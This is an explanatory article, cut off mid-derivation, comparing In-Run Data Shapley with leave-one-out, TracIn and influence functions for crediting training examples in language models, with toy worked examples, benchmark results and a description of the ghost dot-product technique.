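# In-Run Data Shapley and influence functions: crediting training examples from the whole training run or from the final model

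## What does it mean to credit a training example?

Training data attribution scores training examples by their effect on a trained model's behaviour. Researchers use these scores to trace a prediction to its sources, find mislabelled or harmful data, and estimate what a developer might owe the people whose data went into a model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) proposed In-Run Data Shapley, a score that adds up an example's contribution at every training step that used it. An older tool, the influence function, estimates from the finished model alone how that model would differ without the example. The two methods can disagree about the same example, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to noise in the influence function's scores. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary about training and a clear distinction between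 the several quantities that "effect" can refer to.

### How one text changes a model

A language model is a large function that takes in words and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, a primer from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that pretraining is the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word.

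A toy version has 1,000 short training texts, one of which contains the words "the violinist tuned her violin". Early in training, the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.05 after "the violinist tuned her". The loss on that word is the negative logarithm of its probability, here about 3.0. At a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. The loss of the text is the average loss over all its words.

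The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Moving every parameter a little way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. One such move is an update step. The toy model makes each move for ten texts at once, its batch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, z)$$

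Here $w_t$ stands for all the parameters before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\nabla \ell(w_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on text $z$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small number that sets how far the parameters move. After 100 steps the model has gone through all 1,000 texts once, which is one epoch. The parameters at any step are a checkpoint, and $w_{100}$ is the final one.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) note in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that language models often train for a single epoch because datasets are now so large. Each text then updates the parameters at only one step, and what the model had already learned by that step depends on the order of the data.

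Measuring how much a training text helps also requires a validation example, which is a text kept out of training. The scores should explain the model's loss on that example.

### Leaving one text out

The most direct way to find out what a text did is to train again without it. Write $\mathcal{A}(D)$ for the model that a training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ produces from the dataset $D$, and $v$ for the validation example. The leave-one-out effect of a text $z$ is

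$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = \ell(\mathcal{A}(D \setminus z), v) - \ell(\mathcal{A}(D), v)$$

A positive number means that the loss goes up without the text, so the text was helping. Papers differ on the sign, but from here on, positive always means helpful. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls this kind of retraining the "conceptual gold standard". It is seldom practical, because scoring a whole dataset takes one full retraining per example (Zhu and Cangelosi, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025).

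Cost aside, the definition has an awkward property. Suppose the 1,000 texts include two identical copies of the violin sentence and nothing else about violins. With neither copy in the training set, the loss on a validation text about a violinist is 3.0. With one copy it is 2.4, and the second copy adds nothing. Removing either copy leaves the loss at 2.4, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet removing both raises the loss by 0.6. Anyone who deleted every text with a score of zero would delete both. (In a real network the second copy usually adds a little, which makes the effects near zero rather than exactly zero.)

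Bai and Zhi (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*. In their idealised model, the training points fall into groups of interchangeable members, and the learner needs only one member to cover a group. Once every group has at least two members, the leave-one-out effect of every point is exactly zero. Real duplicates are not always interchangeable, but they do matter together. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports BLEU scores, which measure word overlap with a reference answer, for GPT-Neo 1.3B, a language model fine-tuned on questions and answers. The model scored 0.499 on a question whose record had near-duplicates in the training data. It scored 0.086 on a question whose record appeared once, hardly better than the 0.062 for a question absent from training. Each score comes from a single record, so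 the scores illustrate the effect but do not measure its size.

### Sharing the credit: the Shapley value

Cooperative game theory has a standard answer to the problem of overlapping contributions. The Shapley value pays each player in a joint venture the average of what that player adds, over all the groups the player might have joined. For data, the players are training examples and the payoff of a set $S$ is its utility $U(S)$: for instance, how far training on $S$ lowers the validation loss compared with an untrained model. With $n$ examples in the dataset $D$, the value of $z$ is

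$$\phi_z(U) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus z} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ U(S \cup z) - U(S) \right]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $z$ to the set $S$. The weights in front of it add up to the same total for each set size, however many sets of that size exist. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. The examples arrive one at a time in random order, and each is credited with whatever it adds to those already there. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

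It is the only way of dividing the utility that satisfies four axioms at once:

- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them receive the same value.
- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two utilities, each example's value is the same weighted sum of its two values. Scores for single validation texts therefore add up to a score for a whole validation set.
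- Efficiency: the values of all examples sum to the utility of the full dataset.

Now shrink the training set to two overlapping texts, A and B, with these invented losses:

| Training set | Validation loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 5.0 | 0 |
| A only | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| B only | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 4.3 | 0.7 |

If A is added first, it lowers the loss by 0.6 and B then lowers it by another 0.1. If B is added first, it lowers the loss by 0.5 and A then lowers it by another 0.2. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, which sum to the full 0.7. The leave-one-out effects are 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, which leaves 0.4 of the improvement uncredited. If two examples are exact duplicates, and either copy alone or both together lower the loss by 0.6, each copy gets 0.3 under Shapley and zero under leave-one-out. The Shapley value also splits a group's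 worth equally among its members in Bai and Zhi's model.

Leave-one-out fails only one of the four conditions, efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, listed the other three as the marks of an equitable valuation and faulted leave-one-out for failing them, but the definitions show that it meets all three. Wang, Mittal and colleagues therefore class it as a semivalue, a score that meets those three conditions but need not meet efficiency. Whether data valuation needs efficiency is disputed. Yongchan Kwon and Zou later argued that many applications can do without it. A payment scheme needs it because it has to divide a fixed sum, but a developer who only wants to know which texts to drop may not.

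### Data Shapley by retraining

Machine learning researchers had already used the Shapley value to choose among a model's input features. In 2019 Ghorbani and Zou, and also Jia and colleagues, applied it to training data by defining $U(S)$ as the performance of a model trained from scratch on $S$. This score, retraining-based Data Shapley, did well on small problems. Ghorbani and Zou planted wrong labels in three datasets and inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. Data Shapley found the wrong labels soonest in all three, while leave-one-out worked reasonably for logistic regression and did about as well as random inspection for the other two models.

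The sum over subsets is hard to compute because it requires training a model on every subset, and each added example doubles the number of subsets. Two examples have four subsets, and 20 have 1,048,576. Sampling reduces the number of models to train. Ghorbani and Zou draw random orders, add examples one by one, and stop early in each order once further additions barely change the performance. Jia and colleagues found a scheme that needs on the order of $N(\log N)^2$ trainings for $N$ examples, with a guarantee on the error. For a million texts, that is still close to 200 million training runs, ignoring constant factors.

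Wang, Mittal and colleagues raise a second objection, which faster computers would not remove. Retraining-based Data Shapley averages over models trained on many different subsets of the data, and nobody would ever deploy most of these models. It measures the value of data to a training procedure, so the scores are the same for two models trained with the same procedure and data but different random seeds. Someone who wants to know why one particular model behaves as it does learns only how examples affect such models on average. The randomness of training also makes the estimated values unstable from one calculation to the next. The average is still the right quantity for choosing data for future runs, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues recommend the retraining-based version for studying the learning process in general.

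### Three questions behind one score

One meaning of credit is how much a text helped when the model trained on it. This can be measured by comparing the validation loss just before and just after each update that used the text, and dividing the change among the texts in the batch. In-Run Data Shapley uses Shapley values to divide the change, then sums each text's share over the run. Later training doesn't change the credit a text received at an earlier step.

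A separate question is how the final model would differ without the text. Answering it means keeping the initial parameters and the order of the data, deleting the text from the one batch that contained it, and rerunning training from that batch onward. If $w_T$ is the actual final checkpoint and $w'_T$ the one from the rerun, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is $\ell(w'_T, v) - \ell(w_T, v)$. Later training can magnify or erase the text's contribution. Wang, Song and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing. Its effect on the final model shrinks if many similar texts follow, because they teach the model much the same things, but lasts if it remains one of the few texts on its subject.

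Initial parameters and data order are usually random, so training on the same dataset yields a different model each time. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and defines an example's effect as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. The change in the mean is the obvious summary, but it can miss changes in spread. In a small regression task from the paper, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more between runs.

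The answers can differ widely. Suppose the violin text lowers the validation loss by 0.02 at its step. Fifty later texts about string players contain similar information, so deleting the violin text from this run would raise the final loss by only 0.001. Averaged over many fresh runs, removing it raises the final loss by 0.002, while the final losses of any two runs on identical data differ by 0.03. A method that reports 0.02 does not contradict one that reports 0.001, because they measure different effects of the same text.

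The derivation of the influence function assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training always reaches it, which is not true of neural networks. Under this assumption, data order and random seed make no difference, so "this final model" and "the average retrained model" are the same model.

### How researchers test a score

The simplest way to check a method is to remove training examples, retrain, and measure the effect. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on 1,024 training sequences from Wikipedia text. The experimenters picked 50 sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out a different one of the 50, keeping the initial parameters and data order fixed within a seed. They then compared each method's ranking of the 50 sequences with the ranking by measured effect,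 using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. Measuring the effects of these 50 short sequences took 2,550 training runs.

Removing many examples at once produces a larger signal. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, built the most widely used test on this idea, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. It works as follows:

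1. Draw a number of random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction of it.
2. Train a model on each subset, ideally several times with different seeds, and record the average loss on the validation example.
3. Predict the outcome for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predictions and outcomes across the subsets, and average over validation examples.

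*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets. With five seeds for each, the test requires training 500 models. Because LDS averages over seeds, it measures how well attribution scores predict the average retrained model. Attribution scores could perfectly describe what each text did at its own training step and still have a modest LDS.

Seed noise also lowers the correlation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that testing with $R$ seeds per subset divides the ordinary correlation by $\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance from seed noise divided by the variance from real differences between subsets. They estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39 for GPT-2, a small language model, on the WikiText-2 dataset, and at 3.43 for an image classifier. With one seed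 per subset, even a perfect attribution method would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.85 on the language model and 0.48 on the classifier. With five seeds, it would reach 0.96 and 0.77. Low scores in older papers may therefore reflect too few retrainings as well as poor attribution, and comparing scores across papers is risky unless the protocols match.

Adding up individual scores brings back the problem of duplicates, because a sum cannot represent that the second copy is worthless once the first is there. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that one predictor that accounted for which groups of data appeared together reached a rank correlation of 0.738 with the retrained outcomes, while the sum of its individual scores reached 0.386 on the same subsets.

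Retrieval tests avoid retraining. The experimenter takes a query for which the relevant training texts are known, such as a question about a fact that only certain documents state, and checks whether the method ranks those documents at the top. Recall@N is the share of the $N$ relevant documents that appear among the $N$ highest-ranked. The usual baseline is BM25, a standard search-engine formula based on word overlap, which does not use the model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so that it could not have learned them elsewhere, and varied how many documents stated each fact. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the recall of Park and colleagues' TRAK method fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and that of EK-FAC, a version of the influence function for large networks, fell from 0.70 to 0.45,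 while BM25's recall remained high.

When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them should change very little, so a method that estimates leave-one-out effects should give each a small score. Retrieval tests do not measure these effects, so some of the lost recall may come from correct estimates rather than a failure of attribution. This cannot explain all of the loss, because Yu and colleagues recovered 35 to 72 percentage points of recall by changing the loss used to compute the gradients and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document. BM25's success also does not prove that it identifies which documents influenced the model, because the invented facts carried distinctive names, and word matching finds those whether or not the model learned anything from the documents.

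## How does In-Run Data Shapley value examples in a single training run?

In-Run Data Shapley divides credit one update at a time. Wang, Mittal and colleagues compare the results of making a single update with different parts of its batch, instead of comparing models retrained on different subsets of the data.

### The value of part of a batch

At step $t$ the model has parameters $w_t$ and trains on the batch $B_t$. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on text $z$ at those parameters. Take any subset $S$ of the batch. Had the update used only the texts in $S$, it would have produced the parameters

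$$\tilde w_{t+1}(S) = w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_z$$

The utility of $S$ is the resulting drop in the loss on the validation example $v$:

$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell(w_t, v) - \ell(\tilde w_{t+1}(S), v)$$

Wang, Mittal and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. They define utility as the change in loss, so a helpful text gets a negative value in their formulas. But their experiments discard texts with negative values as harmful, which matches the order used above.

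An empty subset has a utility of zero, and the utility of the whole batch is the actual drop. The learning rate stays the same for every subset, so a smaller subset produces a shorter move. Training code usually averages the gradients over the batch. The formula includes that division in $\eta_t$, and leaving a text out does not change the divisor. The utility also holds the run's random choices fixed, including which texts were in the batch, so each subset has only one utility.

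The Shapley value then divides the utility of the batch among its texts. A text outside the batch adds no utility to any subset, so it receives zero for that step by the null player condition.

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Its training data are two copies of the violin sentence, each with the training loss $(w-2)^2$, and the validation loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$. Both copies are in the same batch, and each has a gradient of −4. One copy alone would move the parameter to 0.4 and lower the validation loss from 2 to 1.28. The two together move it to 0.8 and lower the loss to 0.72. The first copy added therefore reduces the loss by 0.72 and the second by 0.56. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each copy a value of 0.64.

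### Adding up the steps

The utility for the whole run is the sum of the utilities at the separate steps, $U(S) = \sum_t U^{(t)}(S \cap B_t)$. By linearity,

$$\phi_z(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi_z(U^{(t)})$$

and this sum is the In-Run Data Shapley value of $z$. In a run of one epoch, only one term of each text's sum can differ from zero.

The exact values of all the texts add up to the total fall in the validation loss. At each step, efficiency makes the values sum to the drop at that step. Adding the steps together cancels every loss except the first and the last:

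$$\sum_{z} \phi_z(U) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[ \ell(w_t, v) - \ell(w_{t+1}, v) \right] = \ell(w_0, v) - \ell(w_T, v)$$

If the loss on a validation text falls from 11.0 to 3.5 during training, In-Run Data Shapley divides the 7.5 drop among the training texts, giving negative shares to those that pushed the loss up.

Now put the two copies of the violin sentence into successive batches.

| Moment | Parameter | Validation loss |
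|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 2.00 |
| After the first copy | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| After the second copy | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The first copy receives a value of 0.72 and the second 0.46, which add up to the full drop of 1.18, even though the two texts are identical. Symmetry guarantees equal credit to identical texts only when they are in the same batch. The condition still formally holds for the summed utility, because it applies only to examples that add the same amount to every subset, and these two copies do not. If two publishers supplied the same article, the shuffling of the data would decide which of them received more credit.

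Whether that is a defect depends on the purpose. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning (2026)* groups In-Run Data Shapley with methods that reject the requirement for attribution to ignore the order of the examples. Letting order affect the values seems right for explaining a particular run, since the first copy did lower the loss by more, but it is harder to defend as a rule for dividing royalties. Wang, Mittal and colleagues observed the same pattern of declining credit in pretraining, where average values shrank towards zero as the run went on.

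### What happens after the step

Every subset at step $t$ starts from the actual checkpoint $w_t$, which all the earlier texts helped to produce. Suppose $S$ contains only the second copy of the violin sentence. Its summed utility is 0.46, because the second step starts at the parameter value of 0.40 that the first copy produced. A real training run on the second copy alone would start that step at 0 and lower the loss by 0.72. Wang, Mittal and colleagues describe $U(S)$ as the cumulative loss change if training had used only $S$. That description holds for each step separately, but the steps together do not form a run that anyone could carry out.

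For the same reason, the method does not count a text's effects on later steps. If the first copy is dropped from its batch and the second step is rerun, the second copy lowers the loss from 2 to 1.28, so the final loss is 1.28 instead of 0.82. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect of the first copy is therefore 0.46, less than the 0.72 credited to it at its step, because the second copy lowers the loss more when the first is absent.

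An example can also contribute more to the final model than In-Run Data Shapley credits it for. A text that introduces mathematical notation might barely improve the model at its own training step, yet help it learn more from later papers. In-Run Data Shapley credits that later gain to the papers. Tracing the gain back to the earlier text requires unrolled differentiation, which differentiates the final loss back through the training updates.

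### The first-order value

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation even for one training step. A batch of 16 texts has 65,536 subsets, and the Shapley formula requires the validation loss after an update with each of them. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this with a Taylor expansion, which uses the derivatives of the loss before the update to estimate the loss after a small update.

The simplest version uses only the gradient. For a small move, the change in the loss is approximately the size of each parameter's move times the slope for that parameter, summed over all parameters. Inserting the update into this rule, and writing $g_v$ for the gradient on the validation text, gives

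$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_v \cdot g_z$$

Each text now contributes a separate term. It adds the same amount whichever other texts are in the subset, so averaging over subsets changes nothing, and its Shapley value for the step is simply its own term:

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t \, g_v \cdot g_z$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when a small step that lowers the loss on the training text also lowers the loss on the validation text, and negative when that step raises the validation loss. Its size depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so a text on which the model does badly can receive a large positive or negative value.

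With the two copies in successive batches, the first-order values are 0.80 and 0.51. They sum to 1.31, more than the actual drop of 1.18, because they are calculated as if the slope stayed constant, while the validation loss flattens as it falls. First-order values therefore add up to the predicted drop in loss, which only approximates the actual drop.

### How texts in the same batch share credit

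The second-order version corrects for changes in slope. It uses the Hessian of the validation loss at the current checkpoint, $H_t = \nabla^2 \ell(w_t, v)$, whose entries describe how the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. The expansion is now

$$U^{(t)}(S) \approx \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_v \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \sum_{y \in S} \sum_{z \in S} g_y^\top H_t \, g_z$$

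The double sum contains a term for each text on its own and two equal terms for each pair. A pair's terms come into play only when both of its texts are present. In a random order of arrival, each text of the pair comes second half the time, so the Shapley value splits the pair's contribution equally between them. The value of $z$ for the step becomes

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx \eta_t \, g_v \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, g_z^\top H_t \sum_{y \in B_t} g_y$$

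The sum on the right runs over the whole batch, including $z$ itself. Near-duplicates have nearly the same gradient. If the validation loss curves upward in that direction, every further duplicate in the batch makes the subtracted term larger, and each copy's value falls. (If the loss curves downward there, the copies reinforce each other and their values rise.)

In the one-parameter model, the first-order value of a copy in the first batch is 0.80 whether or not the other copy is present. The second-order term subtracts 0.08 from a copy on its own and 0.16 from each copy when both are present, which gives 0.72 and 0.64. These values are exact because the validation loss is quadratic, so its derivatives beyond the second are zero.

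Sharing reduces the value of duplicates less than it does in retraining-based Data Shapley, where two exact copies can each receive half the value that one would receive alone. A model seldom learns everything it can from a text in a single small update, so the second copy in a batch is nearly as useful as the first. The correction also shrinks relative to the first-order value as the learning rate falls. For the two copies, it is 20 percent of that value at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.2 percent at 0.001.

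Wang, Mittal and colleagues write that many copies of a text in the training set would lower its value, because the interaction term spreads the credit among them. The term does this only for copies in the same batch. In a dataset of 1,000 texts with batches of ten, two given copies have a 9 in 999 chance of being in the same batch. Copies in different batches affect each other only through the checkpoint, and the earlier copy is credited first.

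Methods for choosing training data during a run face a similar trade-off between relevance and repetition. *Dr. Post-Training (2026)* considers how to pick the subset of a batch whose average gradient is closest to the validation gradient. The objective has two terms. The first favours relevant texts by using the dot product of each training gradient with the validation gradient, and the second penalises training gradients that resemble one another. Many selection methods keep only the first term and take the texts with the highest dot products. This works well if the texts in a batch are not too similar, and the first-order in-run value relies on the same condition.

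### How large is the approximation error?

In theory, the error at each step is of order $\eta_t^2$ for the first-order version and $\eta_t^3$ for the second-order one. Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the approximations on GPT-2 at step 3,500 of training on the Pile, a large public collection of text, with a batch of 16 and a learning rate of 0.0003. They computed reference values by adding the batch's texts one at a time in 1,000 random orders and averaging the actual loss changes. The root mean squared error of the first-order values was about 0.0003.

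That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how widely the values vary within a batch. Rank correlations from two further tests are more informative. At a learning rate of 0.0006, the error was 0.0012 and the Spearman correlation between approximate and reference values was 0.99. At 0.005, far above the usual range for pretraining, the error was 0.0017 and the correlation was 0.79. The approximation evidently orders the texts in a batch well at ordinary learning rates and less reliably at high ones.

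In a separate test of how well each expansion predicts the loss change from an update, the first-order version reached a Spearman correlation above 0.94, and adding the second-order curvature term brought no notable improvement. For a model like GPT-2 at normal learning rates, the first-order version, which takes less compute, seems sufficient unless a batch contains many near-duplicates.

These tests measure how closely the formulas match the Shapley values for a single step, but not how the errors build up over a run. If the validation loss mostly curves upward along the updates, first-order values will be too high at most steps, as they are in the one-parameter model, and the errors will not cancel. The tests also assume the plain gradient update in the definition, whereas the pretraining runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter.

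In-Run Data Shapley avoids the sampling error that affects retraining-based estimates. It computes the exact Shapley value of an approximate utility, while sampling methods estimate the Shapley value of an exact utility from a limited number of random draws. Two texts with the same gradient in the same batch therefore get the same score, and repeating the calculation on the same run gives the same result. A new run with a different random seed would still produce different scores.

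### TracIn, the earlier version of the formula

The first-order formula is older than In-Run Data Shapley. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a family of scores called TracIn. The idealised member of the family, TracIn-Ideal, assumes that the model trains on one text at a time. It credits a text with the whole drop in the validation loss at every step that uses it:

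$$\text{TracIn-Ideal}(z, v) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[ \ell(w_t, v) - \ell(w_{t+1}, v) \right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the text used at step $t$. Pruthi and colleagues proved that these scores sum to the total fall in loss over the run. When a batch contains only one text, that text gets all the credit for the step's fall in loss, so its exact in-run value equals its score.

Real training uses larger batches. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation (2022)* calls the assumption of single-example batches unrealistic, because training on one text at a time would be far too slow. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the exact loss change among the members of a batch, so they used the first-order approximation, which consists of one term per text. Each text's score is the learning rate times the dot product of the gradients, divided by the batch size. This is the same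 as the first-order in-run value if the division by batch size is included in the learning rate.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues say their first-order value is identical to TracIn-Ideal, but Pruthi and colleagues reserved that name for the exact scores with one text per step. The formula that matches for larger batches is their first-order TracIn. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation (2026)* equates the first-order in-run value with TracIn only at a batch size of one. The Shapley derivation adds a principle, missing from the earlier work, for dividing the exact loss change within a batch. It also shows that the dot products are the right division when the loss is close to linear over the step.

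TracIn-Ideal needs the validation text during training and the parameters at every step, and Pruthi and colleagues considered it impractical. Their practical substitute, TracIn-CP, uses $k$ checkpoints saved during the run. With $g_z^{(i)}$ and $g_v^{(i)}$ for the two gradients at the $i$-th saved checkpoint, and $\eta_i$ for the learning rate in the stretch of training before it, the score is

$$\text{TracIn-CP}(z, v) = \eta_1 \, g_z^{(1)} \cdot g_v^{(1)} + \cdots + \eta_k \, g_z^{(k)} \cdot g_v^{(k)}$$

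The derivation assumes that, between neighbouring checkpoints, the model visits each training text exactly once and the learning rate stays constant. It computes the gradients for each visit at the next saved checkpoint instead of at the actual step. With one checkpoint per epoch, the sum at least has one term for each visit to a text.

Single-epoch pretraining breaks the first assumption as soon as there is more than one checkpoint. A text used once, early in the run, still receives a term for every checkpoint, including those saved long after the model trained on it. Pruthi and colleagues offer another reading that fits this case better, in which TracIn-CP estimates what the text would have contributed if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. On that reading, the score makes sense even for a text that was never in the training data, but it no longer records what happened when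 the model actually used the text.

The substitution also removes the effect of order. With only the final checkpoint of the one-parameter model, at 0.72, TracIn-CP gives both copies of the violin sentence 0.33, whereas the first-order values from the steps themselves are 0.80 and 0.51. Pruthi and colleagues consider this in one sense an improvement, because another run would shuffle the data differently, but someone who wants to account for a particular run loses information.

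TracIn-CP scores depend on which checkpoints go into the sum. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared them with scores calculated at every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with the every-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, and using several checkpoints improved the agreement. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, where they had planted wrong labels, they found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. They recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warn that the final model alone could give noisy results because gradients are tiny after convergence.

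Memory limits led them to compute many of their scores from only the network's last layer. Wang, Mittal and colleagues object that this can bias the scores, citing earlier work in which the choice of layer distorted such scores. Avoiding both the few checkpoints and the single layer requires computing a dot product over all the parameters for every text at every step.

### The ghost dot-product

Ordinary training uses only the sum of the gradients over a batch of texts. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, computes this sum in one pass, working backwards through the network from the loss. Getting each text's gradient separately requires either running backpropagation once per text, which loses the advantage of processing the batch in parallel, or storing one number per model parameter for every text. Wang, Mittal and colleagues compute the dot products without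 forming the separate gradients, a technique they call the ghost dot-product.

It relies on the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce an output $s$. Let $b$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$. The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry for each pair of an input and an output, and that entry is the product of the corresponding entries of $a$ and $b$. For a training text $z$ and a validation text $v$, the dot product of the two weight gradients therefore factorises:

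$$\nabla_W \ell_z \cdot \nabla_W \ell_v = (a_z \cdot a_v)(b_z \cdot b_v)$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with $a_z = (1, 2)$, $b_z = (3, 1)$, $a_v = (2, 1)$ and $b_v = (1, -1)$. The direct method builds both weight gradients, which are, row by row, $(3, 1, 6, 2)$ for the training text and $(2, -2, 1, -1)$ for the validation text. Their dot product is $6 - 2 + 6 - 2 = 8$. The shorter method multiplies $a_z \cdot a_v = 4$ by $b_z \cdot b_v = 2$, which also gives 8. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the direct method handles four million entries per text, while the shorter one needs about 5,000 multiplications. Adding the results for all layers gives the dot product for the whole model.

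Pruthi and colleagues had already noted this factorisation in a supplement to their paper. The newer step, adapted from a technique for training models with privacy guarantees, is to take all the ingredients from the backpropagation that training performs anyway:

1. Add the validation text to the training batch and run the model on all of them. This yields every text's $a$ at every layer.
2. Backpropagate from the sum of all the losses. One text's output affects only its own loss, so the pass yields a separate $b$ for each text.
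3. Multiply the two small dot products for each training text at each layer, and add the results across layers.
4. Assemble the parameter update from the $a$ and $b$ of the training texts alone, so that the model does not learn from the validation text.

A text is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments), and a layer has a separate $a$ and $b$ for each token, so the short route must compare every token of the training text with every token of the validation text. For sequences of $L$ tokens, it saves memory only when $2L^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer. At 1,024 tokens, the maximum length in the GPT-2 experiments, $2L^2$ is about 2.1 million. For layers with fewer weights than that, forming the gradients uses less memory and still takes no additional backpropagation.

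The second-order value also requires the product of the Hessian and the batch's summed gradient. This product is the same for every text in the batch, so one extra backpropagation per step is enough to compute it.

*PRISM (2026)* has since used ghost products between all pairs of texts in a candidate batch to choose, without validation data, which ones a language model should train on.

### Speed

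Wang, Mittal and colleagues timed the method while training GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, on one A100 graphics processor.

| Procedure | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Plain training | 76.2 |
| First-order values, ghost | 70.5 |
| Second-order values, ghost | 34.4 |
| First-order values, direct | 4.2 |
| Second-order values, direct | 1.8 |

First-order scoring slows training by about 7 percent, and second-order scoring more than doubles the training time. According to the paper's text, the ghost versions are over 30 times faster than the direct ones, but its own figures give a ratio of about 17 for first-order values and 19 for second-order values.

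These ratios depend heavily on how one writes the direct version. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for their variant of the method, again with GPT-2 Small on an A100. They measured 92.4 examples per second for plain training, 87.9 for ghost scoring and 25.6 for direct scoring, so ghost scoring was only 3.4 times as fast as direct scoring. Both papers nonetheless find that first-order ghost scoring slows training by only a few percent, which matters more than the speed-up over direct scoring to anyone deciding whether to use it. Ding and colleagues also found that ghost scoring caused almost no increase in peak memory, while direct scoring needed two and a half times as much as plain training.

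The overhead is low only if there is enough memory to process the validation text in the same pass. If there isn't, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest splitting the batch into smaller parts and accumulating the gradients, which requires extra backpropagation.

### Choosing the validation data in advance

Each dot product uses the validation gradient at that step's checkpoint, so the developer must choose the validation text before training begins. A single run can score examples against several validation texts. Scoring them against a text chosen after the run would require replaying the training.

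In-Run Data Shapley works best when the data used to judge the model are available before training. A developer who wants to know which training data help on a public benchmark already has the benchmark, and Wang, Mittal and colleagues also mention competitions and regulatory requirements. The method does not suit an investigator tracing an unexpected output of a deployed model, because nobody knew of that output during training. People outside the company that trained the model face another obstacle, because the calculation has to run inside the training code.

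For validation texts that arrive late, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores as TracIn-CP does, though they say it is unclear which checkpoints to save. Wang, Song and colleagues instead store gradient information during training and use it to compute a vector for each training text. They can later compare these vectors with the gradient of any new text at the final checkpoint. The vectors estimate the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, not a text's In-Run Data Shapley value.

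## How does an influence function score examples from the final model?

An influence function uses only the final model and the data to estimate how much the validation loss would change if the model had been trained without a given text. Statisticians developed such diagnostics mainly in the 1970s and 1980s for much smaller problems. One typical study had 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the method to modern machine learning.

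### From a small change in weight to a score

Every text has the same weight, $1/n$, in the average training loss $J(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(w, z_i)$. An influence function assumes that the parameters $\hat w$ minimise this loss. It tracks how the minimum moves when the weight of one text $z$ changes by a small amount $\epsilon$, which makes the loss $J(w) + \epsilon\,\ell(w, z)$. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes the text.

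1. The gradient is zero at a minimum. If the minimum moves by $\Delta$, then $\nabla J(\hat w + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\hat w + \Delta, z) = 0$.
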